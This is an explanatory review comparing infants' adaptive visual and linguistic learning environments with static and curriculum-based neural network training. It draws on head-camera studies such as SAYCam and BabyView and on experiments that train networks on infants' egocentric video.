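# Adaptive learning environments in infancy and static training data in machine learning

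## What separates an adaptive learning environment from a static training set?

An adaptive learning environment changes along with the learner, whereas a static training set is a collection of examples assembled before learning starts that stays the same whatever the learner picks up. Human infants learn in adaptive environments. Their eyesight sharpens, crawling and walking bring new things into view, their parents change how they speak, and the infants choose what to look at. Most machine learning models have learned from static collections of photographs or text, presented in random order.

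In *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, the developmental psychologists Smith and Slone (2017) contrasted the photographs used to train vision systems, which adults take and frame, with an infant's view, which depends on the infant's posture, position and interests. They proposed that the infant's ordered and lopsided experience helps explain how a two-year-old can hear one tractor named and then recognise tractors in general. In *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack (2020) urged machine learning researchers to borrow more widely from infancy, but acknowledged that some lessons might help only with particular tasks.

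### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. A new network can't do anything useful until it is trained, which means adjusting its weights.

The standard method for training a neural network is gradient descent. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) explains it for non-specialists. The network takes an example and produces an output, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the correct one. The training algorithm then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. The update changes w to w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L(w) is its slope at the current weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Each step usually averages the loss over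 a batch of examples, and training repeats the step a very large number of times.

The slope depends on the current weights as well as on the examples, so the order of the examples can change the final weights. Suppose a single weight starts at 0.5 and each example moves it halfway to its target. An example with target 1 followed by one with target 0 leaves the weight at 0.375, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.625.

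In supervised learning, people often supply the correct outputs, for instance by labelling pictures "cat" or "not cat". In self-supervised learning, the correct outputs come from the data. As *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) describes it, the model withholds or corrupts part of its input and learns to predict that part from the rest. Large language models learn this way when they predict the next word of a text. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from broad data of this kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Developers then refine the model in post-training.

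Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones. A chess program, for example, may learn only after many moves whether it has won or lost. Unlike in the other methods, the learner's own behaviour produces much of its data. A program that has learned to keep its queen longer will meet different positions from one that has not.

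### Three ways to supply the data

A distribution gives the probability that each possible example comes up next. In the simplest case, one distribution, D, stays fixed throughout training. Shuffled training does this by presenting examples in random order, so every batch roughly resembles the whole collection. Shuffling is standard in machine learning, partly for theoretical reasons and partly to limit forgetting.

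A fixed curriculum replaces D with a sequence, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, which someone sets in advance. The idea is old. Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020), in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, trace it to early work on balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the controller practised on long, light poles before shorter and heavier ones. They also give the formal definition that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009. If P(z) is the probability of example z in the full training set, then the distribution at step t is

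Qₜ(z) ∝ Wₜ(z)P(z),

where Wₜ(z) is a weight attached to that example, separate from the weights of the network. Three conditions apply. The variety of the data, measured as entropy, must grow from step to step; no example's weight may fall; and the last distribution must equal P. Put simply, training starts with a narrow, easy selection and ends with everything. Later researchers dropped all three conditions, so that an order running from hard to easy also counts as a curriculum.

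In an adaptive curriculum the next distribution depends on the learner's present state. A rule might, for instance, favour tasks that the learner currently solves about half the time. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, write the arrangement as a pair of linked updates:

wₖ₊₁ = U(wₖ; 𝒟ₖ) and pₖ₊₁ = C(pₖ, ℋₖ₊₁).

The learning rule U turns the current weights wₖ and a batch of data 𝒟ₖ into new weights. The curriculum rule C turns the current distribution of tasks pₖ and the training record ℋₖ₊₁, which can include the learner's successes and failures, into the next distribution. Each update affects the other, so two learners with the same rule C can receive quite different data.

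The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) makes the same distinction. It calls a curriculum static if its designer generates all of it before training, even using knowledge of the learner, and adaptive if it depends on something that can be measured only during learning. By this definition, training on shuffled data and training on a fixed curriculum are both static.

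Some real systems are partly adaptive and partly static. In reinforcement learning, tasks may come from a fixed distribution, but the situations the learner meets within them still change with its behaviour. Large AI models also combine the two, although their pretraining data are mostly static. In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out that developers increasingly divide training into phases with different data and goals, which amounts to a coarse curriculum, and that reinforcement learning then adds data that depend on the model's own outputs. Their own method also falls between adaptive and static. They test a series of models of increasing ability, select problems that only models at or above a certain level solve, and train a weaker model on those problems in ascending order of the level required. This order suits a learner of a known level, but it does not change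 once training begins.

### Maturation and responsiveness in infancy

Infants develop through both maturation and interaction with their surroundings. Maturation is change that comes with age, whether or not the infant has learned any particular thing. Sharpness of sight is the clearest example. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues note that newborns see poorly and that their vision gradually improves over the first six months. Learning to recognise a cup does not sharpen an infant's eyesight.

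Age may not be the only thing that sharpens infants' sight. *Visual Maturation at Term Equivalent Age in Very Premature Infants* (Wirth, Naud and colleagues, 2018) describes 54 infants born before 32 weeks of gestation and studied around their due dates. On average, they could make out stripes as fine as 1.54 cycles per degree, compared with 0.99 for full-term newborns in an earlier publication. The extra weeks of visual experience may explain the gap, though a comparison with another team's published figures is weak evidence. The earlier research that Wirth and colleagues cite conflicts. One study tied sharpness to time since conception rather than time since birth, and another found no benefit from additional visual experience. Even if experience does help, it is experience of light and pattern in general, so for comparing infants with machines, sharpening sight still resembles a fixed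 curriculum. An engineer could imitate it by blurring images a little less each week.

A parent who simplifies a sentence because the child does not yet know a word is adapting the input to the child's knowledge. Knowledge usually grows with age, so it is hard to tell which of the two the parent is responding to. Children who are born deaf and later receive a cochlear implant make it easier to tell, because they have less experience of hearing than other children their age. *Tailoring the Input to Children's Needs* (Odijk and Gillis, 2021) reviews earlier findings that the pitch and pauses of speech to these children match those of speech to hearing children with the same amount of listening experience, and differ from those of speech to hearing children of the same age.

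Odijk and Gillis then looked at single words, in more than 200,000 utterances by the parents of 10 children with implants and 30 with normal hearing. Parents' sentences containing a given word grew shorter as the child came closer to saying that word for the first time, and the effect was stronger for the children with implants. Parents seem to be adjusting their speech to the child's progress on individual words, but the influence may also run the other way. Children learn words more easily from short utterances, so they may start saying some words when they do because their parents had already begun to shorten the sentences containing them.

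During much of infancy, both physical development and the infant's own choices affect what it experiences. Learning to crawl depends partly on a maturing body, but where a crawling infant goes depends on what interests it. AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024) summarises a 2023 talk in which Smith listed the learner's control of the input and the constrained order of the data as separate principles.

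Researchers can overlook this distinction when they try to recreate infant learning in machines. Even a faithful head-camera recording is static data for a network trained on it. The recording preserves the choices of the child who wore the camera, but the footage does not change when the network fails to recognise something.

Many experiments described as developmental test only the order of the training examples. For example, *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) compared three preset orders for teaching a robot to count, using a tenth of the data and no pretraining. Accuracy was 90.1% with random order, 85.7% with easy-to-hard and 84.0% with hard-to-easy. The network mastered small numbers before large ones under all three orders, as children do, so the order of the lessons did not cause this similarity. The result is evidence against one easy-to-hard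 order, but it doesn't show what a teacher who responded to the robot's mistakes could have achieved.

Language research has a similar history. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reviews the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. Entrants mostly ordered the text by hand-picked measures of difficulty, such as sentence length, which did not consistently help. Orders derived from the model's own behaviour are newer, and the retrospective reports that they had substantial effects. Inamdar and colleagues, however, list such orders among the entries that failed to beat the baseline.

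### Two learners and two weights

A simple case shows what responsiveness can add in principle. A learner must bring two weights, a and b, to 1. Each training example affects only one weight and halves that weight's error. (Gradient descent does this if the loss is half the squared distance from 1 and the learning rate is 0.5.) Weight b is already at 1, and weight a is at 0, so its error is 1.

If a learner has weight *b* right and weight *a* wrong, four examples aimed at *a* cut its error to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and finally 0.0625. Four examples that alternate between *a* and *b* cut it only to 0.25, because two of them train a weight that is already right. A learner with *a* right and *b* wrong needs four examples aimed at *b* to reach the same error of 0.0625.

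| Four examples | Error left if a was wrong | Error left if b was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, a, a | 0.0625 | 1 |
| a, b, a, b | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| b, b, b, b | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Aimed at whichever weight is wrong | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

No single fixed sequence is best for both learners. If k of the four examples concern a, the remaining errors are (½)ᵏ for one learner and (½)⁴⁻ᵏ for the other. Their product is always 1/16, so any gain for one learner is a loss for the other. An even split is the best compromise, but it needs eight examples to reach the 0.0625 that aimed examples reach in four. The advantage of aiming grows with how much the learner already knows. With ten weights and only one wrong, an even split would need ten times as many examples as aiming.

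The example also overstates the benefit of adaptivity, because it assumes that nobody knows in advance which learner will be taught. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares a teacher who observes the learner after every example with one who knows only the learner's starting point. If the learner follows a fully predictable rule, the two do equally well, because the second teacher can work out every later state and write the whole sequence beforehand. In the case above, a teacher who knows that a is the wrong weight can write "a, a, a, a" in advance.

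Chen and colleagues found a real gain from observing learners whose next guess depends on their current one but is not fully determined by it. In one of their puzzles, the learner searches a grid for a target square, and each example rules out one square. Observing the learner saves a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the grid's side length.

An engineer can train a network, examine where it struggled, and then train a new copy on a better sequence of data. Inamdar and colleagues point out that observing the network during training also takes computing time on every run. Parents cannot start over with a child, and they do not know exactly what the child knows, so responding as they go may be more useful to them than to the engineer.

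### Content, order and response

If a learner does better in a developmental setting, the benefit could have any of three sources, and each needs a separate comparison.

A researcher can test whether the difference comes from the content of the data by training identical networks on shuffled collections of different images, such as infants' views and adults' photographs.

One possible difference is the order of examples. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the training distribution and the order of examples both shape how a network learns, so a fair test of order must keep the content fixed. This is difficult because a curriculum that starts with easy examples and adds hard ones later will usually present the easy ones more often over the whole of training. If a network trained this way outperforms one trained on shuffled examples, the extra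 practice on easy examples may be the reason.

Comparing an adaptive curriculum with a shuffled one cannot show whether the benefit comes from responding to what the learner knows, because the adaptive rule also changes the content and order of the examples. A sharper test is to record the examples the rule chose for one learner and replay them to another. In the two-weight example, the sequence "a, a, a, a" reduces the error to 0.0625 for the learner it was chosen for, but has no effect on the error of the learner who needed b.

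## How does what an infant sees change with age?

An infant's view changes in a fairly regular order over the first two years. Close faces fill much of it at first, and later the infant sees more hands and more objects held up close. Researchers know this mainly from egocentric video, which is filmed with a head-worn camera and shows roughly what the wearer faces. A camera on a tripod would film the same view of the room whatever the child's age. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Contributions of head-mounted cameras to studying the visual environments of infants* that a three-month-old in a seat on the table can easily see the ceiling fan, while an eight-month-old crawling on the rug has a better view of the dirt.

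### What a head camera records and misses

For *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015) gave parents a 22-gram camera attached to a baby's hat, to use at home without a researcher present. The camera covered 69° horizontally and 41° vertically. Infants can detect points of light over a wider area, about 90° each way, so the recordings leave out some of their peripheral view.

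A head camera also follows the head, not the eyes. The two usually turn together, but the head tends to stop short of the target. Smith, Yu and colleagues cite measurements in which the heads of 6- and 12-month-olds stopped less than 5° short of targets within 30° of straight ahead, and more than 10° short of targets 80° to the side. When the researchers tracked the eyes of 13- to 24-month-olds playing with toys at a table, over 80% of gaze fell in a central region covering 36% of the image. Head cameras are therefore good at recording what an infant could see, but can't show exactly what the infant was looking at.

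Selective attention matters most in cluttered scenes. In *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, Zhang and Yu (2025) showed infants first-person scenes and tracked their gaze. The infants attended selectively, so a spoken word had far fewer possible meanings than there were objects in view.

The footage is also sharper than a young infant's vision, which improves about fivefold over the first six months. Simulation may help. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (2026) describes software that can reproduce the movements of a real infant and caregiver from ordinary video. Researchers can then change where the simulated infant's eyes point without moving its head, and blur its vision to match its age.

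### From faces to hands

Jayaraman and colleagues recorded 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months in one Indiana county. Parents contributed about 4.5 hours of video each, without knowing that the researchers were interested in faces. The team took one frame every five seconds, 72,150 in all, and counted a frame as containing a face if at least three of four people saw one. The youngest infants had faces in view for about 15 minutes of every hour, compared with about 5 minutes for the oldest.

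The study compared infants of different ages rather than following the same infants as they grew. Age accounted for 42% of the variation in how often faces appeared, so differences between families could explain much of the rest.

Faces also moved further away as infants grew older. Most of the faces the youngest infants saw were within two feet of the camera, the distance at which the researchers estimated a newborn could make out the iris of an adult's eye. For older infants, a smaller share of faces were this close. At every age, more than half of the faces showed both eyes.

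In *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning*, Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues (2018) estimate how much time with faces this adds up to by the age of three months:

15 minutes per hour × 12 waking hours = 3 hours a day

3 hours a day × 90 days = 270 hours

Twelve waking hours a day, or 1,080 by three months, is a lot for a newborn. Jayaraman and colleagues instead used published sleep norms, which give about 800 waking hours by that age, and estimated that infants see faces for 210 of them. This total and the one based on twelve-hour days both assume that the recordings represent the whole waking day, although parents chose when to film. By 11 months, infants have seen faces for about 620 of 3,100 waking hours, which implies just under 11 minutes per hour after the third month. Researchers care about the early hours partly because babies born with cataracts miss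 that visual experience.

In *From faces to hands*, Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith (2016) examined 143 hours of video from 34 infants aged between one month and two years, and found that infants see fewer faces and more hands as they get older. Smith and Slone report that some part of a person still appears about as often for two-year-olds as for newborns. In over 85% of the images with hands, the hands are touching an object, so older infants get many chances to see what people do with things.

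The change with age looks smaller when the same children are followed over time. In *Detecting social information in a dense database of infants' natural visual experience*, Long, Kachergis and colleagues (2020) used software to find faces and hands in SAYCam, a collection of video filmed from the viewpoint of three children aged about 6 to 32 months. Faces became only moderately less common with age, hands were more common than earlier studies had reported, and the frequency of both varied with the child and the room. The decline in faces may be smaller partly because the recordings begin after the months in which faces are most common.

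### Sitting, crawling, walking and holding

Very young infants see largely what other people put in front of them. According to the review *What have we learned about infant visual attention* (2025), caregivers hold infants who cannot yet move around, so these infants spend much of their time looking at the caregiver's face. Lying on the back or stomach limits how far they can look around. As infants gain control of the head and trunk, their view widens, and once they can sit steadily, they can also play with an object for longer.

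Crawling infants can approach something across the room, but they mostly see the floor on the way. Smith, Yu and colleagues describe a comparison in which crawling infants had to stop and sit up to see another person's face or the object they were heading for, while walking infants could keep both in view. A crawler's view changes within seconds of sitting up, so posture must affect what infants see independently of age.

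Holding an object changes the view again. A toddler's arms are short, so a held object is close, looks large and hides much of the background. Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues note that such views often last about four seconds, while the toddler's head is still. During toy play, the toddler's camera often shows one dominant object, while the parent's shows all the toys.

Toddlers may even hold objects in ways that make them easier to see. *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception* (2026) reports that toddlers tend to turn an object around its longest axis, with that axis horizontal or vertical. Long edges in these directions are easier to detect than slanted ones, and the paper hypothesizes that this may be why toddlers hold objects this way.

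According to Smith and Slone, the shift from faces to hands results from the infant's new skills and changing interests, together with the parents' behaviour. A recording captures the combined effect of these factors, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

### A few people and objects dominate

Infants see some things over and over and most things rarely. The infants in Jayaraman and colleagues' study saw about eight different people on average, but Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues report that for very young infants, two or three people accounted for more than 80% of the images with faces. For older infants, three people still accounted for about 80%.

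Objects follow a similar pattern. Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names*, studied 147 mealtimes from eight infants aged 8½ to 10½ months. They counted anything involving food as a mealtime, including cooking and clearing up. Four people each named up to five objects in each of 5,775 images. Together they named 745 types of object, with a median of eight per image.

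Only seven of the 745 object types appeared in more than 1,000 images each, and those seven made up 33% of all the objects reported. Over three-quarters of the types appeared in 25 images or fewer. Among types seen at least 238 times, the distribution fitted a power law, with the number of types seen x times roughly proportional to x^−2.44. Doubling x therefore divides the number of types by about 5.4.

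The 15 most common objects all had names that at least half of children understand by 16 months. Clerkin and colleagues suggest that familiarity with an object helps an infant pick it out of the clutter and connect it with a word. This result fits that idea but does not prove it, because adults chose the labels and may have been quicker to name everyday things such as cups and spoons than less familiar objects in the same image.

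A later study, *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning* (Clerkin and Smith, 2022), compared what 14 infants saw and heard during 87 mealtimes. On average, each of 40 objects with early-learned names appeared in 45% of mealtimes, but someone said its name in only 7%. When someone said the name, the object was present in the same meal 74% of the time. In meals with both, the object was in view for about three minutes on average, and someone said its name an average of 3.4 times.

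Clerkin and Smith propose that infants learn on two timescales. Over many meals, an infant builds a lasting memory of what a cup looks like, and in one of the few meals where someone says "cup", the infant links the word to that memory. This could explain how infants learn words they rarely hear. But the study measured only what the infants could learn from, and did not test which words they had learned.

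### Why might an uneven mix help?

Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues set out three hypotheses about how an uneven mix of common and rare things could help an infant learn.

The consistency hypothesis is that infants learn from the common items and ignore the rest, which gives them a small, stable set to master. This set can change with age. An infant of 8 to 10 months may often see Cheerios but no grapes, which are a choking risk, while a two-year-old sees plenty of grapes. The child would learn from a series of small sets, each with a lot of repetition.

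According to the bootstrapping hypothesis, infants use what they know about common items to learn about rare ones. An infant who knows cups well can more easily tell where a cup ends and an unfamiliar jug behind it begins.

Desirable difficulty is the idea that rare items improve learning about common ones. Suppose every cup a toddler sees is green. The toddler could learn to identify cups by their colour. This would be overfitting, which means learning a rule that works only for the examples already seen. Occasionally seeing green things that are not cups would make that rule fail and push the toddler towards a better one, such as identifying cups by their shape.

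The hypotheses predict different effects of removing the rare objects from an infant's surroundings. If consistency is the whole explanation, the infant should learn about cups at least as well without them, and Clerkin and colleagues point out that a world containing only the common objects would then be ideal. If desirable difficulty is right, the infant should become worse at recognising new cups. To test bootstrapping, researchers would instead have to remove the familiar objects and see whether the infant finds the rare ones harder to learn. Home recordings cannot provide these comparisons, because every infant sees common and rare things together. More than one of the hypotheses could be true.

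### Simple edges in the first months

Very young infants' views are unusual in their basic visual patterns as well as in their contents. *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants* (Anderson, Candy and colleagues, 2024) compared 25,000 head-camera images from ten infants aged 3 to 13 weeks with 25,000 from ten adults. An edge is a place where brightness changes sharply, such as the border of a window. The researchers measured how many edges each image had, how consistently the edges ran in the same direction, how strong the contrast was, and how much of it came from coarse patterns instead of fine detail.

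They then sorted the infants' images into three groups by these measures and assigned the adults' images to the same groups. The group with few edges in few directions contained 73% of the infants' images and 52% of the adults'. Among images with edges that were both simple and highly visible, over 80% of the infants' showed features such as windows, doors, walls and lights, compared with 30% of the adults'. Such scenes also stayed in view longer for the infants, about 19 seconds at a time compared with 14.5 for the adults.

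With only ten people in each group, the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study. The main significance tests also treat all 50,000 images as independent, although images taken seconds apart by the same person are often nearly identical.

The camera recorded sharp images, so blurred sight does not explain their simplicity. When Anderson and colleagues applied a filter that imitated the vision of an eight-week-old, the share of infant images in each group changed by less than 1%. The filter moved more of the adults' images into the simple group, but that group still had fewer of them than of the unfiltered infant images. Blurring an adult's images therefore does not fully reproduce what a young infant sees.

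Infants may seek out these scenes because they can see them clearly. In laboratories, young infants look longer at bold patterns with a few long edges. Parents may also contribute by leaving babies where the babies are content to look around, as Smith suggests in Indiana University's *The massive scale of daily-life input*. A newer experiment, reported in *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* (2026), gives little support to the idea that infants prefer these scenes. The number of edges affected how long the older infants looked, but had no significant effect on the younger infants or the toddlers. The younger infants may have been unable to see some of the edges, so the result does not rule out a preference.

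The pattern might be specific to homes like those in Bloomington, Indiana, where the recordings were made, because houses are full of straight lines. Smith's group and its collaborators repeated the recordings in a crowded fishing village in Chennai, India, where people have little electricity and spend much of the day outdoors. According to the university's account, the youngest infants in both places saw mostly simple patterns and high-contrast edges, while the views of 6- and 12-month-olds differed greatly between the two. The account gives no figures for the comparison, but it suggests that the simple early views do not depend on living in an American house.

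### Which findings hold in larger and more varied samples?

*Comparing early face experiences across two communities* (Colwell and Smith, 2026) analysed 112,000 images from 44 infants aged 1 to 12 months in an American town and an Indian fishing village. The American infants saw more faces overall, but the Indian infants saw a greater number of different people. In both places, most of the faces belonged to a few people, and faces became rarer and more distant over the first year.

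Two larger collections cover older infants, and both have also been used to train neural networks. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes the earlier one, for which three children wore a camera for about two hours a week. All three were only children at the time, and their mothers were all psychologists. The recordings total more than 415 hours, but Sullivan and colleagues estimate that a child has about a hundred times as much visual experience by age two and a half.

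Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) introduced the larger collection in *The BabyView dataset*. Thirty-one families recorded 868 hours of video with a sharper camera mounted on a child's safety helmet. The camera covers 100° vertically, enough to catch an adult's face and the object in the child's hands in one image, whereas SAYCam's narrower view often cuts off the hands. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) calls BabyView the largest collection of its kind. It is more varied than SAYCam, but in 24 of the 31 families at least one parent had a graduate degree.

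| Recordings | Children | Ages | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 10 | 3–13 weeks | 41.5 |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | 22 | 1–11 months | over 100 |
| Fausey and colleagues | 34 | 1 month–2 years | 143 |
| SAYCam | 3 | 6–32 months | over 415 |
| BabyView | 31 | 5 months–3 years | 868 |

Neither of the two largest collections includes infants under five months, so they cannot be used to check the findings about simple edges or the early abundance of faces. They are better suited to studying objects. Clerkin and colleagues' eight and a half hours of data covered only mealtimes. In BabyView, *Characterizing young children's everyday activities using video question-answering models* (2025) found frequent play in the living room, where the objects may be quite different from those at a meal.

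*Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2026) used an object detector to look for objects across all 868 hours. An earlier analysis, *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects in a large corpus* (2025), searched the same recordings for things that young children often name. A small set of objects again dominated what the children saw, so the imbalance is not limited to mealtimes or to eight infants in Indiana. The analysis also found differences between homes, so children can share the same uneven pattern while becoming familiar with different things.

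## Do networks learn better from infants' views, and does the order matter?

Networks learn to recognise toys better from a toddler's view of a play session than from a parent's view of the same session. The evidence that order matters is weaker. In the main experiment, networks did better when they started with video from the youngest infants, but longer training or a different training algorithm removed much of the advantage.

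### Toddlers' and parents' views of the same toys

In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning*, Bambach, Crandall and colleagues (2018) recorded 26 toddlers, aged 15 to 24 months, playing with their parents and 24 toys. Toddler and parent each wore a head camera and an eye tracker, so the researchers could compare their simultaneous views of the same toys.

The researchers kept only the frames in which the wearer was looking at a toy, about 258,000 from the toddlers and 217,000 from the parents. Human sight is sharpest at the point of gaze, so they blurred the rest of each frame and cropped the frame to the area around that point. They trained some networks on the toddlers' images and others on the parents'. All the networks had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they needed only to adapt to the 24 toys.

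The test used 3,072 photographs, which showed each toy from 128 viewpoints against a black background. The researchers trained ten networks on each kind of view for each of five cut-out sizes. The networks trained on toddlers' images were more accurate at every size, even when the researchers left out the blurring.

Because the collections were fixed and the researchers did not compare different orders, this experiment tested only the content of the data.

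### Large objects and varied views

Bambach and colleagues proposed two reasons for the toddlers' advantage. One is that toys appeared larger in the toddlers' views. The toys that parents looked at mostly filled less than 10% of the view, while many of those that toddlers looked at filled more than 20%. To test the effect of size, the researchers split 10,000 of the toddlers' frames in half by toy size, so that toys filled an average of 19.6% of the view in one half and 6.8% in the other. Networks trained on the half with larger toys did better, presumably because those images kept more detail.

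The other reason is the variety in a toddler's views of a toy, many of which were nearly identical and a few very different. The researchers made three training sets of equal size from the toddlers' images: one of similar views, one of diverse views, and one chosen at random, which kept the toddlers' own mixture. Networks trained on the diverse set did better than those trained on the similar set, and networks trained on the random set did best.

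The published NIPS reviews of *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018) raise a problem with the size result. Toys filled about 75% of the test photographs, compared with about 13% of the toddlers' views. Training images in which toys appeared larger were therefore more like the test images, which could explain some of the benefit. One referee also asked for a comparison in which toys took up the same share of the toddlers' and parents' images, because any remaining difference would then come from variety. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much size and variety each contributed.

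In *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, Tsutsui, Crandall and Yu (2021) looked more closely at how the variety of views affects learning. With 25 images per toy, networks trained only on diverse views reached about 52% accuracy, compared with 32% for networks trained only on similar views. A mixture did better than either. With 100 or more images per toy, a set with three similar views for every diverse one worked as well as the toddlers' own mixture. With only 25 or 50 images, the toddlers' own mixture beat every artificial one, so it must have had another advantage that the researchers did not identify.

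They then tried the same idea on ordinary photographs of 12 categories, including buses and horses, and tested the networks on pictures of three-dimensional computer models. The best mixture of similar and diverse photographs beat a random selection. This experiment again tested content, and it suggests that the benefit of mixing is not limited to toddlers or toys.

### Learning the names of toys

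A second comparison of the two views used the parents' speech. In recordings of 34 parent-child pairs, Tsutsui, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning*, found 1,459 utterances in which a parent named a toy. They took three seconds of video from the start of each utterance and labelled every frame with the toy's name, even if the toy was out of view, so the network had to work out which object each name referred to.

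After 200 naming moments, networks trained on the infants' views correctly named 16.1% of clean test pictures, compared with 8.3% for networks trained on the parents' views. Guessing would give about 4%. More naming moments improved the networks trained on the infants' views but made little difference to those trained on the parents' views.

What the infant was looking at also mattered. Accuracy was 39.3% after training on 298 moments when the infant looked steadily at the named toy, but 8.4% after training on 298 moments when the infant looked steadily at a different one.

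Infants are more likely to look steadily at a toy that fills much of their view, so the researchers checked whether the toy's size in view had an effect of its own. For moments when the infant looked steadily, training on larger named toys gave 24.3% accuracy, compared with 12.2% for smaller ones. When the infant's gaze moved around more, the figures were 17.1% and 12.9%. Larger size in view therefore seems to help even apart from attention.

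This study also tested content. It is only a partial replication of Bambach and colleagues' study because both came from the same research group, used the same toys and reported the same age range. The two studies may therefore share some recordings.

### Children's video and photograph collections

A child's view of toys trains networks better than a parent's view of the same toys, but it is not necessarily the best training data available. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* that standard self-supervised methods do much worse when trained on children's video than on ImageNet. Head-camera footage is shaky, objects often block one another, and a child sees relatively few places.

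A different learning method can narrow the gap. Aw and colleagues gave their network one whole frame of video and a tenth of another frame, taken less than half a second later. The network had to predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame showed what things looked like, so the network mainly had to infer how they had moved.

The researchers trained one version on the 868 hours of BabyView video and another on about 7,000 hours of far more varied video. The BabyView version achieved most of the other's performance on tasks such as tracking points and judging which of two points was further away. These comparisons concern what the videos contain, and they show that a collection's usefulness for training depends partly on the learning method.

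### Training in the order of infants' ages

Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, tested whether networks benefit from receiving infants' views in developmental order. They used head-camera recordings from three age groups:

- 41 hours from ten infants aged 2 to 4 months
- 42 hours from ten infants aged 6 to 8 months
- 40 hours from nine infants aged 10 to 12 months

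Training had three stages of 5,000 updates each. Each stage used 1.45 million frames, or about 13 hours of video, so each run used roughly a third of an age group's recordings. The network received short clips with 90% of the picture hidden and learned to fill in the missing parts.

The researchers compared four conditions, all of which used static training. In the developmental condition, the network trained on video from the youngest group of infants first, then the middle group, then the oldest. The reversed condition used the opposite order. In the random condition, all three stages used video from a mixture of ages. In the adult condition, the first stage used video from adults' head cameras, and the next two used video from the middle and oldest infants.

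After each stage, the researchers tested how useful the network's internal descriptions of video were. In one test, they took a new clip, found the labelled clip with the most similar description, and checked whether both showed the same action. The table gives the percentage of correct matches on two sets of clips. The first set has 10 categories and shows people handling everyday objects, filmed from their own viewpoint. The second has YouTube clips in 101 categories, such as playing the flute.

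| Condition | Handling objects: after stages 1, 2, 3 | YouTube actions: after stages 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 14.9, 21.3, 21.8 | 19.3, 22.3, 24.2 |
| Reversed | 10.1, 10.7, 17.7 | 10.7, 10.6, 20.8 |
| Random | 11.7, 16.5, 20.7 | 12.5, 17.3, 22.8 |
| Adult first | 10.5, 14.3, 19.1 | 12.3, 15.8, 21.7 |
| Untrained network | 10.1 | 10.7 |

The networks had seen different videos by the end of stage 1, so their scores at that point can be used to compare content. The youngest infants' video was clearly the best to start with. To isolate the effect of order, we can compare the final scores of the developmental and reversed conditions, which used video from the same three groups for the same number of updates. The developmental condition finished 4.1 points ahead of the reversed one on one test and 3.4 on the other.

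Its lead over the random condition was only 1.1 and 1.4 points. Random order is closer to how engineers normally train networks, so this comparison is more useful to them. But it is less exact, because the random condition used its own sample of video instead of the same three collections shuffled together.

The effect of order is clearest in stage 2, when the developmental and reversed networks both trained on the middle age group's video. The developmental network, which had started with the youngest infants' video, raised its score on handling objects from 14.9% to 21.3%, while the score of the reversed network, which had started with the oldest infants' video, rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

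### Why did the youngest infants' video help?

Sheybani and colleagues suspected that the youngest infants' video was easier to learn from because it changed slowly and showed simple scenes. Earlier research had found both features in young infants' views. To test this, they made the video from the different age groups more alike and compared developmental and reversed order again.

Training on single frames, in which nothing moves, removed differences in speed. Choosing only frames in which edges made up about 6% of the pixels removed differences in visual complexity between the groups. Each change shrank the gap between the two orders, as did both together. The advantage of developmental order therefore came largely from starting with slow, simple video, and any such video might work as well as video from infants.

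A separate analysis also pointed to slowness. The researchers looked for a small set of patterns that could be combined to rebuild patches of two consecutive frames. Twelve patterns captured 95% of the variation in the youngest infants' video, while the oldest infants' video needed 33. When the researchers used single frames, the difference between the groups disappeared.

Slow, simple video also produced larger gradients, the slopes that guide each update. When gradients are close to zero, thousands of updates may improve a network little. This fits the result for the reversed network, which scored no better than an untrained one after 10,000 updates on older infants' video.

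### How strong is the evidence for order?

Developmental order also worked best with two other learning methods, one of which used a different type of network. The advantage was smaller, possibly because both methods learn from still images and so benefit only indirectly from slow change.

The experiment was small. Each condition had three runs, each age group had at most ten infants, and the main network had six layers instead of the usual twelve. The developmental network's final scores of 22% and 24% were also low, so it is unclear whether the same order would help a network that already performs well.

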